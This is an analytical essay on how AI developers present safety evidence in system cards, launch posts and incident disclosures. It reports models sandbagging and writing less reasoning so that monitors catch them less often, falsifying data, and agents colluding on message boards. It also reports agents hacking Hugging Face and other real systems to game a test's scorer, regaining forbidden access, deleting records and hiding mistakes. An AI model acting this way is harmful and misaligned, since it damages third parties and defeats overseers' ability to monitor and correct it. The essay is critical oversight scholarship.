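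AISI's results, which OpenAI includes in the system card, contradict the obvious conclusion that Astra always stays within its limits when a hacking test gets difficult. AISI simulated hard hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for instance by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, the number fell to 2 in 500.

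No real systems were at risk, and Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be fake. AISI doesn't yet know whether this affected its behavior. The card gives no score for Sol on AISI's test, so Astra may still behave better than Sol. The launch post's section on alignment doesn't mention AISI's result.

On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of such limitations. The card now warns that a rate of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world, and that the test covers only two planted targets. The card's opening summary now has a sentence directing readers to these limitations, but the separate safety overview doesn't include it.

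#### When the measuring instrument changes too

Astra's reasoning is harder to read, which also weakens some of the evidence that it is better aligned. In one study, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of its coding tool and had an AI monitor look for misbehaviour. The monitor raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53%. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI says Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating.

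If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, its 73 flags would represent about 81 real cases. Astra would have had just as many if the monitor had caught only 42% of its cases. There is no evidence that the monitor's performance fell that far. OpenAI expects many severe cases to be obvious from the model's actions alone, and in its tests a monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Astra probably did misbehave less, but the size of the improvement is less certain than the 53% figure suggests.

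Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Astra showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check is useful, but it misses any suspicion that a model didn't write down.

Apollo Research, an outside tester, interpreted its own favourable results more cautiously. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra often said during Apollo's tests that it was probably being evaluated, including in about half of samples at the highest reasoning setting, and Apollo had only three days for testing. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

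#### How the launch post describes the bad news

According to the launch post, the finding that Astra is harder to monitor is "based on tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring". In the system card, OpenAI also describes a standard set of tests that gave Astra no instruction to hide anything. On these, a monitor that read only the written reasoning was worse at working out what Astra had done than what Sol had done, mostly because Astra wrote less.

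In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, but didn't ask it to evade the monitor. Astra still wrote much less, and the monitor missed some of its attacks, though it had caught every attack when OpenAI didn't mention monitoring. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught them all.

The launch post's sentence is a half-truth because it suggests that the problem appears only on request. The safety overview is more careful and says the findings are "largely" from such tests. Since OpenAI published the fuller account on the same day and linked to it, the launch post looks more like careless summarising than an attempt to hide the results.

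The most worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told the models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge without letting a monitor notice. The monitor caught Sol nearly every time but Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Transformer, a news site, quotes the sentence without the word "reliably". Either Transformer cut the quotation short or OpenAI softened the sentence later, though the card's change log lists no such edit.

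Transformer also says that Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, thinks Astra is already underperforming on purpose. Williams made the weaker claim that he is "very worried" it is doing so on safety tasks it doesn't like.

Commentators found OpenAI's bad news about Astra easier to believe than its good news. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* finds no convincing evidence that Astra was more aligned than Sol and cannot rule out that it was only pretending to be. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* ranks OpenAI's claims by its writer's confidence in them, with Astra's hacking ability first and its reduced monitorability second. That ranking is sensible because a company has little reason to invent a finding that makes its product look dangerous, unless the danger also helps sell it.

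OpenAI's spending on safety monitoring is another clue to how seriously it takes the remaining risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the new monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed, and calls this a more honest statement of that risk than any launch claim. But a company might also pay for monitoring as a precaution against something it thinks unlikely.

### Claude Mythos Preview: best aligned and most dangerous

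Anthropic made a similar pair of claims about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but put them closer together. In a system card passage reproduced in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, Anthropic calls the model its best-aligned to date "by a significant margin". Two sentences later, it says the model probably poses "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it has released.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls this one of the card's most important admissions and notes that Anthropic asks how both claims can be true. Simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose an old model does something reckless in 10 of every million tasks and its successor does so in 4. If the company trusted the old model with one million tasks and trusts the successor with five million, reckless acts rise from 10 to 20. A more capable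 model may also do more damage each time.

Anthropic's explanation fits this pattern. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that Mythos Preview is much more capable than earlier models, is used with less supervision, and is better at getting around restrictions. The first of the report's four core findings includes both the phrase "best-aligned" and a warning that the model sometimes takes "concerning actions" to get past obstacles. In the fourth, Anthropic admits errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The report concludes that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

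The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces more detail from the card, which reports that Anthropic had seen the model take reckless and excessive measures to finish difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions also appeared to try to hide that they had done so. These cases don't contradict the claim that Mythos Preview is better aligned than its predecessors, because a model that misbehaves less often can still misbehave badly.

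Either passage would be unlikely to mislead someone who read it in full, though someone who heard only "best-aligned" would miss the warning. In these documents, Anthropic attached the qualification to the claim, as Grice's passer-by should have done. OpenAI did the same in its safety overview but not at the top of its launch post.

Anthropic's report at first overstated the scope of a test of the system that monitors the model's training. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that testers had tried to beat only one key component of that system. The original wording might have led readers to think that the whole system had been tested and had held up. Anthropic recorded the correction on the report's first page after the cover, so readers can see what changed.

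"Very low" is also hard to interpret. By the time it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had changed its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low", because of recent incidents in hacking tests. Its summaries don't give a probability for either phrase, so readers can't tell whether the estimated risk has doubled or risen a hundredfold.

### What the developers can say in reply

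Nearly everything unfavourable about Astra and Mythos Preview in this section comes from the developers' own reports. OpenAI built some of the tests that exposed Astra's ability to evade monitors and published AISI's and Apollo's findings alongside its own. If critics punish only the companies that disclose bad results, they give other companies a reason not to look for such results.

Some details are also dangerous to publish. OpenAI doesn't name the software in which Astra found unknown security flaws. It also keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks private, though it has shown them to selected outsiders. Anthropic says it redacts text that would help people misuse its models, and commercially sensitive text that wouldn't benefit the public enough to justify publishing it. The second reason is easier to abuse. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic asks an internal team and some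 outside reviewers to read the redacted text and judge whether the redactions are appropriate.

Developers have also become more open about the weaknesses of their tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic admits its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe. That would weaken the evidence behind its statements about alignment, so the company also relies on monitoring its models in actual use.

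In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that the design of a safety test matters as much as its results, Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model that refuses every question about suicide could score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, while failing people who need a sympathetic answer. A model may also refuse a harmful request at first but give in after several follow-up questions. Anthropic therefore recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if any of its replies is inappropriate.

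Testing whole conversations would be better than testing single replies, but the results would look worse. Suppose each of a model's replies has an independent 2% chance of being bad. The model would pass 98% of single-question tests but fail about a third of conversations with 20 replies (1 − 0.98²⁰). A developer that switched to testing conversations could look much less safe than a rival that kept testing single replies, even if its model were safer.

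## Late or missing safety reports and narrow readings of promises

When a company releases a product without a system card, readers can't check the reasoning the card would have contained. In 2025, Google and xAI each released a model without a safety report, and OpenAI released two products without one. Three of the four reports came later.

The companies had promised governments more than this. Nolan and Kahn (2025) describe three such promises in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading developers agreed to publish reports, including safety test results, for major public releases of models more powerful than the state of the art at the time. That October, companies including Google accepted a G7 code of conduct that committed them to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limitations. They made similar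 promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

| Release | What was missing | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research, February 2025 | The system card came weeks after launch | None reported |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, late March 2025 | No model card by 9 April | Google had tested the model, and a card was "forthcoming" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | No system card | It was "not a frontier model" |
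| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | No results from tests for dangerous capabilities at launch | An adviser said that xAI had run such tests |

Google had the weakest excuse, since it could hardly argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of the state of the art after advertising it as its most capable model yet and claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that a report was forthcoming, but a week later it still hadn't published a card. None of the promises they quote includes a deadline, so Google could have kept saying "forthcoming" for months without literally breaking one. The results eventually appeared, and by June Stein-Perlman was criticising them.

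Google also said it had tested the model before release. Dan Hendrycks, an xAI adviser, said much the same about Grok 4. Neither said how the tests had gone. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August.

Google and OpenAI now publish long reports on their main models, including the 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. Most recent arguments are about which releases and safeguards a promise covers.

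### "Experimental", "preview" and "not a frontier model"

OpenAI's explanation for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report is better than it sounds. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo as saying the model "is not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card". According to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, the company later added that it introduced no new modalities (such as sound or images) or ways of interacting with the model. The White House promise covered only models that went beyond the state of the art, so if GPT-4.1 didn't, OpenAI kept that promise.

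OpenAI itself decides which models count as frontier. Its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025, the day after GPT-4.1 launched. It applies to "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release (its examples are o1 and o3) and to smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, settles unclear cases. OpenAI also promises to publish its results for "major deployments", a phrase that is also open to interpretation.

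Suppose a developer releases eight models in a year, publishes safety reports on five, and calls the other three "experimental", "preview" and "not frontier". It can then truthfully announce that it has published a safety report for every frontier model it fully released. Most readers will think it has reported on every model they can use.

These labels can have honest purposes. Google warned users to expect flaws in the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling it "experimental". But a developer can use such a label and still publish a safety report, as OpenAI did when it called GPT-4.5 a "research preview" and released the *GPT-4.5 System Card*. If the public can use an experimental model for the same work as a finished one, the label is a poor reason to tell them less about the model's risks.

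### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. Its launch post, quoted by Fortune (2026), promised "our most comprehensive cybersecurity safety stack to date". The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said the High level meant "activating the associated safeguards". An ordinary reader would take this to mean all the safeguards OpenAI's framework attaches to that level.

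While most of those safeguards protect against people who might misuse or steal the model, the disputed one protects against the model itself. The clause calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally, and it sets no further condition. But the next column of the same table, which describes the risk, refers to a model that can bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

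The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company had already explained this in a note near the end of the system card, where it said it had "recently realized" that the wording of its safety framework was ambiguous.

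OpenAI's reading has some logic, because the table matches safeguards to risks. If the risk arises only when a model is autonomous, perhaps the safeguard should apply only then too. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments it can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. That suggests it should have written up those safeguards and made the argument there, instead of treating the lack of autonomy as an exemption.

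In April 2025, before anyone had a stake in the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised the rule much as the Midas Project later did, but added "probably". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote on X that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The critics' reading seems better to me, though the "probably" is some evidence that OpenAI didn't invent the ambiguity.

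A bigger weakness is how OpenAI decided that the model lacked autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a coding benchmark. It was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity, the other half of its own condition. It applied the High level for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough, but it withheld the safeguards because it did "not yet have evidence" of autonomy. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

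The system card contains some evidence that should have made OpenAI less sure. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work, though this doesn't prove it could run an attack without direction. OpenAI also said that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a formal report on the safeguards. If the critics are right, OpenAI lacked both the report and the monitoring needed to support it.

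Whether "activating the associated safeguards" was technically true depends on whose reading of the framework is correct. Either way, someone who read only the introduction wouldn't learn that OpenAI was leaving out a safeguard that its framework appeared to require. The note makes deliberate concealment less likely, since a company trying to hide the omission could have said nothing, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI noticed the ambiguity only when the clause was about to impose a burden on it.

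#### What happened next

The dispute matters legally because of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and it bans misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune corrected the headline of Nolan's article to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation.

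No public ruling on the complaint has followed. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the suit's two claims as unfair competition and public nuisance, and notes that no court has ruled on them. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

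OpenAI promised in February to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way.

### Other narrow readings

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes similar cases at other companies. She writes from the side of the Midas Project, which made the accusations, but she includes the companies' replies.

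On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Asked about this, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had also run extra safety tests and that the update had passed them.

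Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro the following week, this time with a card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. She may be wrong, since letting the same model think for longer can also raise its score. But Google's first answer was weak even if it was true, because it addressed which model produced the improvement, while the promise depends on how much performance improves.

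xAI's framework of August 2025 barred it from releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is, if anything, more dangerous in a model that acts on its own. Whoever is right, a reader of the original rule had no reason to expect the exception.

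A developer with two sets of rules can also mislead by truthfully saying that it follows the less strict one. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher considers this framework much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic could therefore say that it follows its legally required framework, and customers might assume it meant the stricter policy they had heard of. Nothing in Gallagher's article suggests that Anthropic has said this to mislead anyone.

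One of OpenAI's two frameworks, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), includes "loss of control" as a risk category, which covers being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian article relaying Fortune's reporting, explains that OpenAI is supposed to give each new model a risk level from one to three in each of four categories. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had published no such levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

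OpenAI replied that it complies with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under that framework, but has no separate rating for loss of control. The Astra card includes a lot of evidence about loss of control, such as tests of whether monitors could catch the model misbehaving. OpenAI may have assigned the levels privately, but a reader can't tell whether Astra received one, or which one.

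Companies have a strong incentive to read their promises narrowly. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying it created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But if a company would have to stop selling a model that crossed a threshold, it will look hard for reasons to think the model hasn't crossed it.

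### How outside indexes score silence

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven experts grade each area of a company's work from A to F and choose their own weights for the indicators.

| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | Yes |
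| OpenAI | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | D- | No |

The institute seems to count missing evidence against a company. It criticises xAI for having no data on its models' AI research abilities and finds "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at the company. On the index's scale, where an A is worth 4 points, the five companies that answered the survey average 1.83 and the four that didn't average 0.58. Companies with poor safety practices may also be less willing to answer questions about them, so this gap doesn't measure the penalty for not answering.

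The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers updated in December 2025, scores companies on what they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a 0 on the indicator for how it acquires training data. The report cites a system card in which OpenAI says that it used public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users and human trainers. That answer may be true, but under this scoring a vague answer gets no more credit than no answer.

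A zero on this indicator does not show whether OpenAI acquired the data properly. A low overall grade from the Future of Life Institute is harder to interpret, because it could reflect bad practices, undisclosed practices, or both.

### What to infer from a gap

A late report should worry readers more as time passes, because slow editing explains a delay of a week better than a delay of more than a month. Suppose that 80 of 100 new models have good test results and 20 have bad ones. Developers publish 48 of the good reports at launch and another 24 within a month. They publish four of the bad reports at launch and six more within a month. On launch day, 48 models have no report, and a third of them have bad results. A month later, 18 models have no report, and 10 of them (56%) have bad results.

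GPT-4.1's missing card supports a different inference, because OpenAI had said it wouldn't publish one. If the company's stronger models fell short of its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, GPT-4.1 probably did too. But a business couldn't infer from this how easily users could get GPT-4.1 to break its safety rules, since a less capable model can also have weaker safeguards. The business would have to test this itself or ask OpenAI for its results.

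The gap with GPT-5.3-Codex was in the safeguards, so OpenAI was relying on the model's good behaviour and lack of autonomy, with weaker protection if it had misjudged either. The gap does not show that the model was misaligned, and OpenAI thought its monitoring suggested that it wasn't.

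## How developers announce incidents

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. (An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser.) Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events but doesn't name the agents' developer. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that the agents were its own, and said so publicly the next day.

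Developers usually have to announce an incident before they know everything that happened. They often publish a longer account later, which readers can use to check the first.

### OpenAI's first account of the attack

OpenAI (2026) titled its 21 July post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Someone who saw only the headline would learn that two companies were cooperating, but not that one company's models had attacked the other. OpenAI admits this in the post's second sentence.

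Two fuller accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| OpenAI on 21 July | What a reader might conclude | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" | OpenAI caught the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's alert concerned later activity in its own network |
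| The models went after "test solutions" | They wanted the answers | They mostly wanted to know how the test was scored |
| They had "a rather narrow testing goal" | Each model stuck to its own task | Some agents set their own task aside to help the group |
| Nothing about agents communicating | The agents worked separately | About 1,200 agents shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack |

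The claim that OpenAI discovered the activity internally is the most misleading of these. It comes straight after a description of the attack on Hugging Face's servers. But the activity that set off OpenAI's alert on 19 July played no part in that attack, which Hugging Face had already stopped and announced. In the next paragraph, OpenAI credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack, so a reader who continues would probably understand that Hugging Face had discovered it.

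OpenAI could reasonably say that it was still learning the facts. It couldn't have known on 21 July how many agents had taken part, since the outside investigators needed over a thousand transcripts to determine the number. They also found that the agents had worked out the test's answers within hours of setting up the message board, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's early guess about the motive was natural.

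OpenAI's account also left out the message board, which is harder to excuse. In the first hours of 20 July, the company's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had been using to leave each other messages, so it knew that agents were communicating when it published the account. It could have said so in a sentence. Perhaps whoever wrote the post hadn't heard about the messages, or thought they were a technical detail.

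### The update of 28 July

A week later, OpenAI added that it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. The next day, the security company Malwarebytes wrote in *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents and was presenting the attack as an isolated event.

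OpenAI hadn't said that. It had compared everything else with an attack it called unprecedented, so hundreds of lesser incidents would have been consistent with its statement. In the next paragraph of its update, it disclosed that agents had used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. Malwarebytes should have read more carefully, but its mistake shows how easily readers miss such a qualification. Soon afterwards, CTech carried a Reuters report that OpenAI's investigators had uncovered additional incidents, though Reuters couldn't determine how many.

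In July, OpenAI also said that no models "planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. Customers had reason to care, because OpenAI had first described the main culprit as a "pre-release" model and, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), was seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model. The August report supports the July statement, but it also discloses that on 19 July, agents running on an internal model from the same family as the forthcoming Astra regained administrator access to a system inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI stresses that the later stages of this model's training were different. The July statement was true because it covered only the attack on Hugging Face, but a customer waiting for Astra would probably have wanted to know about the other case.

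Some errors in the update seem unintentional. OpenAI said on 28 July that it had deactivated the model behind the attack. On 29 July it found a little-used version from the same family still running, and shut that down too.

### "Could have" and "should have"

The August report also shows that OpenAI had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, other responders found that agents had taken over a piece of OpenAI's software. They fixed what they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July, but agents regained internet access the next day.

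OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A shorter OpenAI post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that the same signals "should have" done so. OpenAI admits fault only in the second version, since "could" means just that an earlier response was possible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs.

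Here the shorter document was franker, unlike with Astra's launch post and system card. It also says that the incident "should never have occurred". OpenAI may have written the technical report with lawsuits in mind, since it mentions that outside lawyers were key partners in its response. Or two teams may have edited the same sentence differently.

One phrase in the technical report is hard to defend. In a letter of 4 August published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), a group of state attorneys general complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its testing environment was secure or isolated, adding, "It was not". Three weeks later, OpenAI still headed a section of its report with the claim that such tests "were conducted in a secure environment". The text under that heading is more careful and mostly describes what OpenAI intended its controls to do.

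### What the outside investigators could look at

OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders in. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices, and OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had complained about in the data. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. They call the exercise an excellent precedent.

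The investigation was narrower than the phrase "independent investigation" suggests. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could study, 26 June to 13 July. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation and response were out of scope, so the public has only OpenAI's word on who ignored which warning. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public, and the investigators changed some of their wording and tone after its comments. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

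They also admit to worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone in again. They stand by their findings, but this worry could have influenced their praise of OpenAI's openness.

Congressman Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had failed to release the logs he had asked for, and Senator Blumenthal (2026) accused the company of limiting independent accountability. The investigators did see over a thousand unredacted transcripts, so Casar's complaint is really that the public hasn't seen them.

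### What "misconfiguration" leaves out

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models were attempting exercises in a test environment run by a partner company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a "misconfiguration" and, elsewhere in the post, a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner".

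Neither word shows who made the mistake. Irregular may have set up the machines wrongly, Anthropic may have asked for the wrong thing, or each may have assumed the other had checked. Anthropic does say that both companies could have tested the connections beforehand and reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. It also promises to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The words "as if" imply that the responsibility was shared, even though the promise sounds generous.

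A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distanced the company further from the incident by blaming a misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment". The phrase correctly says where the misconfiguration was, but most readers will take it to mean that the third party caused it.

More importantly, a misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet but not what they did there. In another incident mentioned in the same August post, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions even though there was no misconfiguration.

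Other people's summaries both understated and overstated what the models did. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), says that the models gained access "due to a misconfiguration", which makes the wrong setting sound responsible for the break-ins at three organisations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of the test environment, but Anthropic had said that they used a path that was already open.

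### Anthropic withdraws an explanation

In July, Anthropic also said the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew this and said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make "such strong claims" about what Claude believed.

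In later experiments, researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the incident, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

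In July, Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. In September, the company said this might have been luck, because the model usually continued when researchers re-ran the attack.

The July post already contained much of the evidence against the first explanation. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had kept attacking after recognising that its target was a real system, and that Mythos 5 had written that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. Careful readers could therefore have reached a harsher conclusion than Anthropic did. Publishing these details was less risky for Anthropic than calling the models misaligned, but a company that wanted to hide the problem would have been unlikely to include them.

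In its July post, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and reached a database. In September, Anthropic said the model had also deleted records belonging to its target. Anthropic did not say in either post whether it knew about the deletions in July.

Anthropic's first search was also less complete than it sounded. The company said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access", but it had missed some others with access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases "of similar or worse severity". That is much better evidence, but the wording, like OpenAI's in July, does not rule out milder incidents.

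### How long it took to tell people

A developer can announce an incident promptly after discovering it and still leave people exposed for months.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it couldn't reach one organisation |
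| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September |
| OpenAI's access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |

Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest incident and three days to notify the first organisations. Slow detection is a failure of monitoring, while a developer that delays notification after detecting an incident has either decided to wait or failed to make a decision. That delay matters more here because people can't change a stolen password if they don't know about the break-in.

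The Medicare case has both problems. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government about the access 12 weeks after it happened. By then, OpenAI had known for between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found out. On 6 October, an OpenAI executive called this "not good enough".

Both companies can fairly reply that much of their disclosure was voluntary. The reply is strongest for Anthropic's first three incidents, because the two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the public might never have found out. OpenAI had less choice about Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used accounts on four other services, but it didn't name the services. The public learned that day that Modal Labs,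 a cloud computing company, was a victim because its technology chief told Reuters that agents had hacked a customer's assets. OpenAI may have been letting the other companies decide whether to come forward.

The reply hardly works for what OpenAI now calls the "wiki incident". Its agents had used a nearly abandoned German website for software developers as a message board, leaving roughly 17,000 posts. When Reuters reported this on 4 September, OpenAI said it was "unable to meaningfully respond" to a report it hadn't had a chance to review, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026). The researchers hadn't yet published it, so the statement was probably true. But people would naturally conclude that OpenAI was hearing about the posts for the first time. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*,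 reports that the company had kept quiet about them for weeks.

OpenAI could have answered from its own records without seeing anybody's report. The next day it acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour in future. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes both statements.

### Six examples and tens of thousands of incidents

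On 16 September, OpenAI published six examples of its models misbehaving. Those listed in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures* include hiding mistakes, making up information and uploading files to the internet in order to cite them. Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had got past monitors and other safeguards.

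The larger number covers two companies, so readers can't conclude from it that OpenAI admitted to six incidents and hid the rest. According to Mother Jones, the companies also deliberately provoke this kind of behaviour in internal safety tests, and Axios's sources knew of no tangible harm from most of it.

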